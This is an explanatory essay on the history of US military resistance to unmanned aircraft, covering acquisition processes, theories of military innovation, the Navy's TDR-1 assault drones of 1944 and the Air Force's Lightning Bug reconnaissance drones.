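# Why militaries resisted adopting unmanned and autonomous systems

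## How a service adopts a weapon, and what counts as resistance

An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, whether someone steers it remotely or it acts by itself. Engineers in the United States began building pilotless aircraft, now commonly called drones, during the First World War, and by the 1940s the armed forces had some that worked well enough to use in battle. On the day of victory over Japan in 1945, General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, predicted that airplanes with no men in them might fight the next war. They did not, and for decades the services (the branches, such as the Army, Navy and Air Force, that train people and buy equipment) developed and tested drones, then often cancelled them, underfunded them or gave them only minor jobs.

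Better technology did not end the pattern. Grant (2020), in *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, points out that after the Cold War the services had money, mature drone designs and a need for drones. They still bought mostly simple, fairly cheap models for undefended airspace, such as the Predator, and turned down stealthier ones built to survive air defenses, such as the DarkStar and the X-45. Some people blame pilots protecting their jobs, others point to budgets or rivalry between the services, and a fair number think the services judged the machines correctly. Most of the documented history is American, so the argument depends a good deal on how the American military buys weapons.

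### Remote control, autonomy and the changing names

A person flying a remotely controlled drone makes the same decisions as a pilot in a cockpit, but from further away and over a radio link. An autonomous system carries out some task, such as navigating or choosing a target, without a person directing each step. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst whom Schneider and MacDonald interviewed in *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, divides autonomy into three separate questions, though people often treat it as a single scale that starts at remote control. The first is how closely a person supervises the machine. Someone may have to approve each action, may be able to step in, or may have no way to intervene in time. The second is how complex the machine is, from a tripwire up to a car that plans its own route. The third is which task the person has handed over.

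The last question matters most for weapons. A pilot who fires a homing missile can't call it back, but the pilot picked the target. Scharre contrasts this with the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches a wide area for enemy radars without its operators knowing in advance which one it will attack. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that worked similarly. After a scout reported Soviet ships, the crew would fire the missile over the horizon, and it would fly a large search pattern to find them because they would have moved by the time it arrived. The US therefore had a weapon that searched for its own target well before the remotely controlled Predator became famous. An objection to machines choosing targets doesn't apply to a Predator with a crew at the controls, and someone who objects to both probably has a different reason for each.

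Official names blur this further. The military used the term "remotely piloted vehicles" (RPVs) in the 1970s, later "unmanned aerial vehicles" (UAVs), and then "unmanned aircraft systems" (UAS). Caitlin Lee, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, notes that the Pentagon uses UAS while the Air Force prefers "remotely piloted aircraft". Some of the changes are practical. "System" includes the ground station, the data link and the people who run them, which can cost more than the airframe. The Air Force's term stresses that a trained person is flying. It also suits a service led by pilots, though that is an interpretation, not a documented motive.

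The Pentagon's 2012 definition of unmanned aircraft, which Lee adopts, excludes cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and artillery shells. This rules out even the Tomahawk that searches for its target. As a result, a military that buys thousands of missiles can look more hostile to unmanned weapons than it is.

### From requirement to squadron

A new weapon starts with a requirement, the official statement of what it must be able to do. The request usually comes from the operating command, the part of a service that would use the weapon day to day, and the service chief's staff decides whether to back it. From 2003 to 2025, most large requirements then went to a council of senior officers from all the services. According to Grant, as of 2020 the council's analysts asked whether a gap existed and whether the military could close it without new equipment before the council validated the need.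 Commanders in a war could make an urgent request, which shortened the process from seven or more years to between two and five.

An operating command can stop a drone at this stage by not asking for it, or end the program later by withdrawing support. In the 1980s the Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs American spy satellites, secretly developed a stealthy long-range reconnaissance drone. Estimates of its price passed $500 million per aircraft. Its sponsor within the Air Force was Strategic Air Command, which the Air Force was then disbanding. The drone was cancelled in December 1992, and Grant gives both the price and the loss of its sponsor as reasons.

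Money to develop a weapon comes through a budget process that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara set up in 1961. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, a civilian, manages it (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Each service drafts a multiyear spending plan, the Secretary's office revises it, and the President sends a request to Congress in February. A drone therefore competes first with whatever else its own service wants to buy. Once funded, development passes through three decision points. Officials decide at Milestone A whether the technology is worth maturing, at Milestone B whether to award a development contract, and at Milestone C whether to begin producing in small numbers. Pentagon civilians can halt a large program at any of these points.

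Each service largely runs its own tests before and after those decisions. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a news report on a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, lists the main testing agencies as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Air Force Test Center and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. GAO wanted test plans to include agreements for collecting feedback from the people who would use the weapon, and only the Navy did not concur. What testers ask a drone to do can determine whether it is adopted, and the service that writes the test plan may not want the drone.

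Congress must fund purchases, normally one year at a time. Its committees can cut a program or "fence" its funds, which means forbidding the Pentagon to spend them until it meets some condition. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, the Pentagon must also notify Congress when a program's costs exceed set limits, which now start at 15 percent over the current estimate. Longer commitments need special permission, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a program qualifies for multiyear buying only if its funding is stable and its design is unlikely to change much, as with destroyers and submarines. Drones that improve every year are a poor fit for that rule. Congress can also fund things a service never requested, sometimes because a contractor is in a member's district.

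A service has adopted a weapon when ordinary units use it regularly, with permanent funding, people and training. Buying the weapon is not enough, because the service also has to declare it fit to issue. In July 2026 the Army handed that decision to officials who each oversee a group of related programs (Edwards 2026, *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy*). The service then has to form units, open a school, stock spare parts and give the operators a career with posts worth competing for. The service chief and the personnel staff control nearly all of this. Outsiders can force the Air Force to buy unmanned aircraft much more easily than they can make it promote the people who fly them.

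The rules are changing. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered an end to the joint requirements system, returning responsibility for requirements to the services after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. Under a November version of the order, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a board co-chaired by the Deputy Secretary and the nation's second-ranking officer may still change or terminate a service's requirement, but only "by exception". Lawmakers accepted parts of Hegseth's wider program in a December 2025 law but voiced concern about others, including the requirements changes, according to Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda*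 (2026). They have also asked for a comparison of at least three requirements approved under the old process with three approved under the new one.

Delegating authority downward is meant to speed up acquisition, and it may well do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) warned that it could also weaken oversight by the Secretary's office and the Joint Staff. This could help or hinder the adoption of drones, since a service now has to persuade fewer people if it wants one but also answers to fewer people if it doesn't.

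### Telling resistance from good judgment

Resistance means refusing, delaying, underfunding or restricting a system for reasons other than its expected military value. The last condition matters most, because a competent service ought to reject a bad weapon.

Cancellation on its own is weak evidence of resistance. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026) lists many failures unrelated to drones. The Space Force dropped a ground control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion. The Army is putting nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets into storage because they fell short of what soldiers needed. The Navy stopped work on four of the six frigates it had under contract. Delay is also weak evidence, because new weapons take an average of 12 years to reach the troops, according to a second GAO report titled *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (December 2026). A drone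 that takes ten years is therefore not late by the Pentagon's usual standard.

Distrust among users doesn't prove resistance either. Schneider and MacDonald began their research after hearing Marines describe their worries about unmanned aircraft, especially when a strike would land near them. A Marine who fears that a drone will hit the wrong people is making a judgment about its military value. That judgment may be mistaken, but it isn't resistance in the sense used here.

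Officers seldom put their motives in writing, so resistance has to be judged from behavior, and refusing a trial is one sign of it. An officer who doubts that a drone works has good reason to want a trial, so one who blocks a cheap trial, or ignores a good result, probably has some other concern. But trials take money, aircraft and time from other work, so it is fair to compare a refusal with the trials the same people approved for crewed aircraft in the same years.

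A double standard can also be evidence of resistance, as when a service cancels a drone for crashing too often or running over budget but tolerates worse from a crewed aircraft. According to GAO, the F-35 fighter finished its original development program more than a decade late and $250 billion over plan, and the Pentagon kept it. That doesn't prove bias against every drone cancelled for less, because the services had built their plans around the F-35, and a drone with a narrower job may not justify the same patience. But if the two aircraft were competing for the same job, the service should be able to explain the different treatment in terms of what each could do.

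When a service stores a drone that has done its job in combat, bars it from the missions it flew or lets its units dissolve, the decision is harder to attribute to anything other than resistance. Doubt about whether the drone works can't be the reason, but a change in the enemy could be. A slow drone that did well over undefended territory may be useless against modern missiles, and a service preparing to face those missiles could drop it in good faith.

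None of these signs proves resistance, but the case is stronger when several appear together and when the same officials treated a competing crewed system differently during the same period. A drone's supporters deserve equal scrutiny, because contractors and members of Congress have interests of their own. When they overrule a service, that doesn't show the service was wrong.

### Theories of why militaries change

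Why militaries adopt or resist drones is a small part of the larger question of why armed forces take up some new ways of fighting and not others. In a 2006 survey, Adam Grissom sorted the answers into four schools, and a historian following each one would look at different records.

Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He argued that large organizations run on routine, and that officers rarely overhaul how they fight unless outsiders make them. In his account, civilian leaders step in when a foreign threat grows alarming enough. In the well-known British case, civilians pressed fighter defenses on an air force that preferred bombers. If Posen is right, militaries should adopt drones when they face a serious threat and civilian leaders order them to. Deborah Avant doubted that civilians pay such steady attention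 to military matters, or have the time to.

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen agreed that bureaucracies are built to resist change, but found that civilians had a fairly small part in starting major innovations, though they could protect or speed up one already under way. Money also mattered less than he had been led to expect. Innovation depended on whether respected senior officers created a new promotion path, so that young officers who took up the new way of fighting could rise to high command. The US Navy created such a path for aviators between the wars, and some of them became the admirals who ran the carrier fleet. For drones, the equivalent question is how far their operators can rise. Lee notes that until 2016 Air Force drone pilots could hope to command a wing at only one base, Creech in Nevada. A wing is a large unit whose commander is often on the way to becoming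 a general.

A third group of scholars thinks services change because they compete. Owen Cote's 1996 dissertation on the Navy's submarine-launched ballistic missiles is a standard example. The Navy and the Air Force competed for shares of the nuclear mission and its budget, which drove the Navy to innovate. By the same logic, a service that has ignored drones for years should take an interest once another service looks likely to get the mission. Competition can also work against drones if a service sees them as a threat to the crewed aircraft that justify its budget.

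Another explanation is service culture, the shared beliefs within a service about what it is for and what its members should do. In *The Masks of War* (1989), Carl Builder blamed the Air Force's devotion to flying for its early lack of interest in intercontinental missiles, despite an obvious Soviet threat. Elizabeth Kier argued in *Imagining War* (1997) that culture limits which options officers can take seriously. French commanders between the wars believed that short-service conscripts could not carry out an offensive, so they saw defense as the only choice once politicians cut the term of service to a year. German officers had seen more promise in such troops. Theo Farrell, partly in work with Terry Terriff, stressed norms, the beliefs about what is proper and possible that soldiers pick up from their profession and from foreign armies.

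Culture is the easiest of these explanations to misuse, because almost any decision can be attributed to it afterwards. A researcher who uses it needs to state in advance what the members of a service believe and what those beliefs rule out. Grant, one of several scholars who have since applied these theories to drones, points out that pilots were among the first to promote unmanned aircraft. This conflicts with the simplest cultural explanation, that pilots oppose any aircraft that flies without them, so it may matter which pilots were involved and how senior they were.

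## An unproven weapon against one that already works: the assault drones of the Second World War

Grant's observation that pilots were early promoters of unmanned aircraft is true of the first drones the US Navy sent into combat. Delmar Fahrney, a naval aviator, ran the program. Rear Admiral John Towers, also a naval aviator, backed it but later did as much as anyone to shrink it. The program produced the TDR-1 assault drone, a cheap twin-engine aircraft that a crew in a second plane steered into its target by radio and television. The Navy decided to end the program a few weeks before it used the drone against Japanese positions, with some success, in the autumn of 1944.

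An earlier generation of pilotless weapons had mostly failed. Between 1917 and 1921 the Navy and the Army each built an "aerial torpedo", a small biplane full of explosives with no radio link. A gyroscope kept it on course. In the Army's version, the Kettering Bug, a cash-register counter measured the distance flown, then cut the engine and folded the wings so that it fell. Werrell (1985), in *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, counted 8 successes in 36 attempts, with 7 of 24 for the Bug and 1 of 12 for the Navy's torpedo. The Navy's single success covered 1,000 yards. (Keane and Carr (2013), in *A Brief History of Early Unmanned Aircraft*, attribute all 36 attempts to the Bug, apparently by mistake.) Senior officers had been enthusiastic. Major General George Squier, the Army's chief signal officer, compared the Bug with the invention of gunpowder, and the officer in charge of it foresaw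 building as many as 100,000. The Navy gave up in 1922, a year after its last test flight, which lasted less than two minutes.

### Target drones

Radio control returned in the 1930s because fleet commanders wanted more realistic practice for their antiaircraft gunners. Admiral William Standley, the Chief of Naval Operations, had heard British officers praise the Queen Bee, their radio-controlled target plane, and in March 1936 he asked the Navy's technical bureaus for something similar. The Bureau of Ordnance replied that the cost was "out of all proportion to the benefits" (Howeth, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, 1963). Standley ordered the work anyway, about five weeks later.

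Fahrney took charge in July 1936 and coined the name "drone" in his first half-yearly report. On an early flight with a safety pilot aboard, the controls were crossed, so the harder Fahrney signalled right, the tighter the plane turned left. The first flight with nobody aboard was on 15 November 1937. Fahrney opened the throttle by radio from the ground, and a control plane took over at 200 feet and flew the drone for about ten minutes. The drone then landed so hard that its undercarriage collapsed. A second attempt in December went well.

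The carrier *Ranger* fired at a drone on 24 August 1938. Its gunners were exceptionally well trained but missed on both runs. Keane and Carr write that the guns destroyed the drone, but Howeth, citing the ship's report, says it crashed afterwards, when smoke hid it from its controller. Target drones were in routine use within a year or so, and their evasive flying showed how poor the fleet's defenses were.

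### From target to weapon

Fahrney proposed an armed version in August 1936, a month into the job, but the Navy wasn't interested. It had already turned down a television-guided missile from Vladimir Zworykin of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1934, and it turned Zworykin down again in 1937. The Bureau of Aeronautics, which bought the Navy's planes, didn't order a torpedo plane converted to radio control until March 1940, when Europe was at war.

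Towers, who headed the bureau, supported the drones at the time. In a letter of 17 January 1941, the bureau asked that the technique of flying torpedo-carrying drones "be pushed to a conclusion". Keane and Carr place Towers's push a year later, but Howeth cites the letter by date and file. That autumn the bureau suggested converting 100 obsolete torpedo bombers. Towers also insisted that factories outside the aircraft industry must be able to build any new drone, because the industry had no capacity to spare for an unproven weapon. After Pearl Harbor the Navy needed its old bombers for training, so it had to build new drones that met Towers's condition. The TDR-1 had a steel-tube frame from the bicycle maker Schwinn and a pressed-wood skin from the piano maker Wurlitzer, according to Air & Space magazine's *The First Drone Strike—in 1944*.

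A pilot could ferry the TDR-1 to its base in a removable cockpit. Ground crews then stripped it for pilotless flight and loaded up to 2,000 pounds of bombs. An operator flew the drone by radio from a modified Avenger, a carrier torpedo bomber, that followed behind. A television camera in the drone's nose sent the view ahead to a five-inch screen in the Avenger's rear cockpit. The operator found the target on the screen and steered the drone into it. In a demonstration in July 1944, the Avengers stayed an estimated six to eight miles from their drones, so the crews did not have to fly over the guns they were attacking.

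Captain Oscar Smith, who was not an aviator, pressed hardest for the weapon. Eight days after Pearl Harbor, unaware that the program existed, he wrote to the Chief of Naval Operations to suggest putting radio control in torpedo planes. "We need no suicide squad," he wrote. When no answer came, he wrote again and asked to run the project himself. He soon had a planning post in Washington and used it to arrange tests.

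On 9 April 1942 a drone's camera picked up the destroyer *Aaron Ward* at eight miles, with the control plane 20 miles further back. The drone dropped its torpedo 300 yards from the ship, and the torpedo passed underneath as planned. Ten days later another drone crashed into a raft being towed at eight knots. Werrell puts the controller 30 miles away in that test, while Keane and Carr give the distance as 11 miles. The accuracy impressed the officers who watched, but they also listed what the drone still lacked, including a way for the control plane's crew to know where it was in poor visibility.

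### The size of the order

In early May 1942, Admiral Ernest King, by then commander of the whole fleet, saw films of the tests and ordered the drones readied for combat in quantity as soon as practicable. The number of drones ordered changed repeatedly over the next two years.

| Date | Planned number | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | 200 | First order, half from the Navy's own factory and half from the Interstate company |
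| May 1942 | 1,000 | Increase by Vice Admiral Frederick Horne, King's deputy, after the films |
| August 1942 | 500 | Cut at Towers's request |
| March 1943 | 3,000 | Increase by Horne after King approved Smith's plan for combat units |
| Spring 1943 | 2,000 | Compromise with the Bureau of Aeronautics |
| March 1944 | 388 | Reduction to a combat test |

Supporters wanted the first attack to be large so that the Japanese would not have time to develop countermeasures. Early plans called for 18 squadrons with 162 control planes. The Bureau of Aeronautics worked out that this would take 10,000 people, including 1,300 aviators, and about $235 million. In June 1942, Towers asked for the number of drones to be cut to 500.

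Werrell calls what followed a "Catch 22". King didn't want to use the drone piecemeal, as armies had used tanks and poison gas in the First World War. Towers didn't want to mass-produce it until it had proved better than existing weapons. Both positions ruled out a small, early trial in battle, which was the obvious way to settle the argument.

In the autumn of 1943 Horne sent Smith to Pearl Harbor to discuss using the drones in the Pacific. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Pacific Fleet's commander, refused. The fleet was now advancing with conventional weapons, and he would not spare carriers or airfields for an experiment. In February 1944 Captain H. B. Temple, the new head of the guided missile program, reported that the need for the drone was declining and recommended reducing the program to a combat test.

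### The trial in the Solomons

The Navy gave the test to Special Task Air Group One (STAG-1), which reached the Russell Islands, in the Solomons, in June 1944. On 30 July it sent four drones against a Japanese freighter beached on Guadalcanal. Three hit the ship, though one of their bombs failed to explode, and the fourth overshot by about ten feet. Commanders at Pearl Harbor saw the film of the test and approved combat missions.

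In the first attack, on 27 September, two of four drones hit a beached merchant ship on Bougainville that the Japanese were using as an antiaircraft position. Over the next month the unit attacked gun positions, supply caves, a lighthouse and the town of Rabaul. Its worst results came at a bridge near Rabaul, where it lost eight drones in two missions without a hit. Gunners shot down two of them and possibly a third, and on the second mission three lost their television picture. On 23 October, three of six drones hit ships.

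Published totals for the campaign differ, and so do the success rates they imply.

| Account | Drones used | Reached target area | Hits | Share of all drones | Share of arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy chronology; Keane and Carr | 46 | 29 | 18 | 39% | 62% |
| Air & Space magazine | 46 | 31 | about 15, counting damaging near misses | about a third | about half |
| *Navy Assault Drones* | 46 | not given | 18 to 29 | 39% to 63% | not given |
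| Pacific Wrecks, summary | 42 or 45 | not given | half, as claimed | 50% | not given |
| STAG-1 war diary, ships and lighthouse only | 46 | 29 (from the chronology) | 7 | 15% | 24% |

The Navy chronology is HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995*, and the third row comes from a history blog, *Navy Assault Drones (1936-1944)*. The blog's upper figure of 29 hits is probably a mistake for the number of drones that arrived, which Werrell also gives as 29. The account closest to the records is Pacific Wrecks' *Special Task Air Group One (STAG-1)*, which quotes the unit's war diary day by day. The diary's entries add up to 46 drones, excluding two that the unit later flew as practice targets, so the website's totals of 42 and 45 are too low.

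The diary also helps explain what the Navy meant by a hit. Six drones struck ships directly and one demolished the lighthouse. The chronology's other 11 hits were on targets such as gun positions and parts of Rabaul, and for these the diary often records the drone exploding in the "general area" of the target. The 39 percent figure is reasonable if a hit means an explosion close enough to do some damage. It is far too high as a rate of direct hits on single objects, although six of the nine drones that reached a ship hit it.

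Accounts of the cancellation differ partly because they date different events. Werrell writes that King ended the program on 8 September 1944, and *Navy Assault Drones* reports that STAG-1 got a 30-day extension. Keane and Carr say the unit disbanded on 27 October, but according to the diary, only some of its detachments left that day and two drones were still flying on the 28th. The relevant date for judging the Navy's motives is 8 September, nearly three weeks before the first combat mission.

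### The case against the drone

In 1942 the opponents' main concern was scarcity. The Navy was losing the Battle of the Atlantic, its pilot training was behind schedule and the aircraft factories were overloaded. Towers worried about "premature commitments of funds, materials and personnel" that the Navy needed immediately for other things. The bureau made the same complaint in 1943, when Horne wanted 3,000 drones.

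The TDR-1 was also slow. *Navy Assault Drones* gives it a top speed of 125 knots, compared with 220 for the Avenger that controlled it. Nimitz objected to its speed and poor maneuverability, and suggested converting dive bombers instead. The Navy's inspection board had already recommended in January 1943 that the drone's controls be installed in an advanced bomber. Much of the TDR-1's poor performance came from Towers's rule about factories, which limited the designers to engines and materials that the aircraft industry didn't need.

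The electronics were unreliable, and the tropical climate made them worse. According to Werrell, 17 of the 46 drones lost never reached their targets. Nine had mechanical failures, five had television failures, and Japanese gunners shot down three. A drone that reached the target area could still be useless if the operator couldn't make out a small or indistinct target on the screen. Interstate also fell behind on its production contract, and investigators traced one crash to a structural defect.

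By 1944 the strongest argument against the drones was that the Navy's carrier planes already worked. In October, while STAG-1 was attacking beached ships, a force with 17 carriers destroyed 804 Japanese aircraft in five days of strikes, according to the chronology, and carrier planes sank the battleship *Musashi*. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Naval Aviation in WWII* counts 174 Japanese warships and 447 merchant ships sunk by Navy and Marine aircraft over the whole war. Temple thought the Navy's striking power lay in its carriers and found that carrier planes could not control the drones in their existing form. King agreed in April 1944 and told Horne to concentrate on weapons that carrier squadrons could use.

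### Was it resistance?

Most of these objections concerned the drone's military value, so they don't count as resistance. Towers was right to doubt a program of 10,000 people for a weapon nobody had used in battle. But that was an argument against mass production, and a weak one against a small trial. The first 12 drones arrived in December 1942, and the eventual trial needed about 50 drones, a few Avengers and some island airstrips. The Navy could probably have held it in 1943, before the carriers made the drone look unnecessary. The drone's supporters share the blame for the delay, because King and Horne held out for a large first attack. King also restricted knowledge of the drone to those who had to know, which probably made it harder for Smith to win over commanders in the Pacific.

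Combat only partly tested the objection that the TDR-1 was too slow. Only three of the 46 drones were lost to gunfire. When the unit flew its last two drones as targets for Army gunners, one survived until its third run and the other until its fifth, and an attacking drone needs to survive only one. However, in combat the drones attacked Japanese garrisons that the war had passed by, and gunners at the Rabaul bridge shot down at least two of four drones in a single mission. Every ship the unit attacked was aground, so no one learned how a TDR-1 would fare against a moving warship with its guns firing, the kind of target used in the 1942 tests. Only six prototypes of faster versions were finished before the program ended.

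Temple's finding about carriers should have been properly tested, but it wasn't. Keane and Carr report that experiments aboard the training carrier *Sable* and the escort carrier *Charger* had shown that TDR-1s could operate from carriers. In the Solomons, STAG-1 used Avengers as control planes and flew them from land, but Avengers also routinely flew from carriers. Changes to the equipment might have met Temple's objection, and in 1952 the carrier *Boxer* launched six armed drones against targets in Korea.

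The success of the carriers was a good reason to stop buying drones in bulk, but it didn't show that crewed planes were better for every job, especially attacking strong defenses, where the drone's main advantage was that its crew stayed out of range. No American died in STAG-1's attacks. Five Marine squadrons struck the Rabaul area alongside the drones on 15 October, which gave the Navy a chance to compare the hits, costs and losses of crewed planes and drones, but King had already closed the program. His decision to end it before its combat trial is the closest this story comes to resistance, though by then the Navy had two years of test results, and King's doubts seem to have been about whether the carriers needed the weapon.

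In *Innovation From the Sea*, a thesis on the Navy's drone policy from its beginnings, Marzluff (2016) concludes that the Navy itself has been the greatest obstacle to its drones, through internal discord and weak advocacy. There was certainly discord over the assault drones, and Werrell also lists opposition from naval aviators among the causes of their failure. Weak advocacy is harder to see in this case, at least until 1944, since the fleet's commander wanted thousands of drones.

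The Army also turned the drones down, which counts against the explanation that naval aviators resisted them to protect their carriers. The Army borrowed a TDR-1 in April 1943, tested it and returned it in December. In the autumn of 1944 the Navy offered the Army Air Forces the whole program, including drones, control sets and trained people. General Arnold, who had promoted flying bombs since the 1930s, declined on 25 October.

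Arnold's own service was trying something similar at the time, with much worse results. In Operation Aphrodite, two men took off in a worn-out B-17 bomber carrying 18,500 pounds of explosives, set the radio controls and parachuted out over England. A second aircraft then guided the bomber to its target. On the first mission, on 4 August 1944, one bomber crashed and killed its pilot, the Germans shot down another, and the remaining two missed by 500 and 1,500 feet. A parallel Navy project lost its first plane and both crewmen, one of them Joseph Kennedy Jr., when the explosives went off in the air. Its next drone hit an airfield on an island near its target, according to HistoryCentral. The Army added television and better altitude control and kept trying until January 1945, but none of its bombers hit the assigned target. Aphrodite had the backing of generals but its equipment failed, so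 it resembles the aerial torpedoes much more than the TDR-1.

Target drones were adopted more easily than any of these weapons. The Bureau of Ordnance objected to their cost and to tests crowding its proving ground, but they took part in their first fleet exercise 27 months after Standley's order. Commanders at sea had asked for them, and the Navy needed only a handful at first. They also took no mission away from anyone. Missing one might embarrass a gunner, but it didn't threaten his job, and it strengthened the case for new guns. Buying assault drones in the thousands would have meant taking aviators from other squadrons and, if Smith had got his way in the Pacific, airfields and perhaps carriers as well. The Army was just as willing to buy target drones, and during the war it bought more than 3,800 from Radioplane, a company founded by the actor Reginald Denny.

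## Drones that no one inside the service would defend: Lightning Bug and DASH

The Navy gave up on the TDR-1 before seeing it in combat, but the Air Force knew well what its Lightning Bug could do. This jet reconnaissance drone flew about 3,400 combat sorties in Asia between 1964 and 1975, but the Air Force still disbanded its drone group in 1979. In the 1960s, the Navy bought 746 DASH drone helicopters to attack submarines, and by 1971 it had taken them all off its ships.

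In *Air Force UAVs*, Ehrhard (2010) blames part of this record on the lack of a constituency, people inside a service whose work depends on a system and who will defend it. A drone needs such people at every level, from the flight line to the chief of staff. Crews and mechanics find its faults and make it reliable. Their command has to ask for more drones, staff officers in Washington have to protect the funding each year, and the chief has to choose the drone over something else when the budget shrinks. In wartime, an urgent need or outside money can make up for a missing level, but in peacetime the drone has to get through every annual budget, and losing support at any one level can end the program.

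### Someone else's money

In September 1959 two officers on the Air Force staff were discussing what would happen if the Soviet Union captured the pilot of a U-2 spy plane. A contractor asked them about using the Firebee, Ryan Aeronautical's jet target drone, which neither officer knew anything about. Ryan had a proposal ready by April 1960. Two weeks later the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, whom they later put on trial.

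General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, backed a $70 million contract for the first version, Red Wagon, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the CIA agreed. But the project soon ended after Harold Brown, the Pentagon's civilian research director, held up the money. He wanted to spend it on Oxcart, the very fast crewed spy plane that led to the SR-71.

The drone survived because the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) had its own secret budget. The Kennedy administration had set up the NRO in September 1961 to coordinate spy satellites and aircraft for the CIA and the armed forces. The NRO worked through Big Safari, an Air Force office that modified aircraft with very little paperwork. In February 1962 Ryan received a little over $1 million to turn four Firebees into reconnaissance drones, and the Air Force declared the system operational 91 days later. In a test that May,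 F-106 fighters couldn't get a radar lock on the drone from the front, and the missiles they fired from behind failed to bring it down.

A team of Air Force officers from the NRO then looked for a command to fly the Lightning Bug. The head of Tactical Air Command (TAC), which ran the fighters, "wanted no part of unmanned aircraft", according to the officer who led the briefing. Several offices in Strategic Air Command (SAC), the nuclear bomber force, also said no before its director of operations, Major General William Blanchard, immediately accepted. The drone cost SAC very little, because the NRO bought the aircraft and the Air Force paid only for flight crews and support staff. It also took very little away from other work, unlike the Navy's assault drones, which would have taken thousands of people.

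### Over China and North Vietnam

A DC-130 transport carried the Lightning Bug under its wing and released it in flight. It flew a programmed route at 500 to 600 knots, took photographs on film and came down by parachute in a recovery area. On later missions, a helicopter caught the parachute in mid-air. Nearly 30 people worked directly on each mission, and commanders usually waited days for usable intelligence.

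The first flights, over China in August 1964, went badly. SAC lost several drones and got two reels of film from seven missions. It sent its senior maintenance officer, Major General A. J. Beck, to fix the operation or shut it down. Beck obtained more drones, dealt with a feud between SAC's people and the contractor's, and put a wing commander in personal charge. The program needed an experienced flying organization to stop the losses, even though the NRO could pay for replacements.

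The political advantage of having no pilot soon became clear. The loss of Powers's U-2 had helped wreck a summit meeting, but when China shot down a drone in November 1964, the *New York Times* ran a short front-page story and little came of it.

SAC also used drones for missions on which it would never have sent a pilot. On 13 February 1966 it sent a drone to North Vietnam as bait for an SA-2, the type of missile that had brought down Powers. The drone transmitted the missile's guidance and fuse signals to a crewed plane at a safe distance until the missile destroyed it, and American engineers used the data to build jammers. Eugene Fubini, a senior Pentagon research official, called the flight "the most significant contribution to electronic reconnaissance in the last 20 years".

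North Vietnam shot down 16 of 24 high-altitude drones in late 1965. SAC's commander, General John Ryan (no relation to the company), wanted a drone that could fly beneath the monsoon clouds, and Big Safari's contractor had one in combat in just over six months. The main low-altitude series eventually flew 2,369 missions, which Ehrhard puts at almost 70 percent of all drone sorties in the war. (He gives the total as both more than 3,400 and more than 3,500, but the lower figure fits the percentage better.) The Air Force bought more than 1,000 drones and lost about 200 of them in combat, or roughly one for every 17 sorties. At first, helicopter crews failed to recover 40 percent of the drones they went to catch. By 1972 they caught more than 98 percent, and enemy defenses were destroying only 2 to 3 percent.

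The Air Force depended on the drones most in December 1972, during the Linebacker II bombing campaign. It was the height of the monsoon, and cloud kept crewed planes from photographing the damage. At the peak of the campaign, SAC flew 77 drone sorties while the crewed RF-4C flew 12, and the drones covered 93 percent of the targets to be photographed for damage assessment. General John Vogt, who commanded the fighter forces in Vietnam, said neither the SR-71 nor his own reconnaissance planes could do this job.

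Even so, drones flew only 12 percent of American reconnaissance sorties in 1972 and an average of 3 percent over the whole war. General Robert Marsh, who directed the Air Force's drone purchases from 1969 to 1973, later called them "more of a novelty in Vietnam than any real capability". That understates what they did in December 1972 but describes their place in the war as a whole fairly well.

### From one command to another

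By 1966 the fighter generals wanted the drone that TAC had turned down four years earlier. Their pilots were taking most of the risk over North Vietnam, but SAC decided from Nebraska where the drones would fly. TAC formed a small drone unit of its own to drop chaff, the metal strips that confuse radar. The unit was ready in August 1968, three months before a bombing halt left it without a mission. After the war, Vogt still complained that a tactical commander needed drones "under his control, not subject to diversion".

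Some of the bomber generals had also come to support drones. When John Ryan arrived at SAC in December 1964, LeMay ordered him to get to know them. Ryan flew to Florida, put his hand on one, said "There, I touched that little son-of-a-bitch" and flew home. Five years later, as chief of staff, he sent an officer around the world to brief the Air Force's top generals on the value of drones. His successor, General George Brown, also supported them, so the Air Force had a chief of staff who favored drones from August 1969 to June 1974. By 1972 it ran 14 of the 16 major American drone programs.

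But the Air Force still wasn't used to paying for them. In 1969 low-altitude drone operations cost $100 million for equipment and another $250 million to run. Those figures left out much of the drones' support, including 75 jamming sorties a month by Air Force and Marine planes. As long as the NRO paid, no Air Force commander had to compare their cost with that of fighters or bombers. Secrecy also hurt the drones, because few people outside SAC's special crews and a small group of senior officials understood how they worked. John McLucas, who ran the NRO and later the Air Force, said the rift between the two organizations had "hamstrung USAF learning".

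In 1974 the NRO, by then mainly a satellite agency, handed its drones, U-2s and SR-71s to the Air Force. SAC had held on to the drones for more than a decade while the NRO paid for them. In 1975 General Robert Dixon, the head of TAC, wrote to his counterpart at SAC, General Russell Dougherty, arguing that a single command, TAC, should manage all drone development. Dougherty stalled at first, but he was facing cuts to his forces and would now have had to pay for new drones himself, so he gave way. TAC took over on 1 July 1976, less than two years after the NRO's funding ended.

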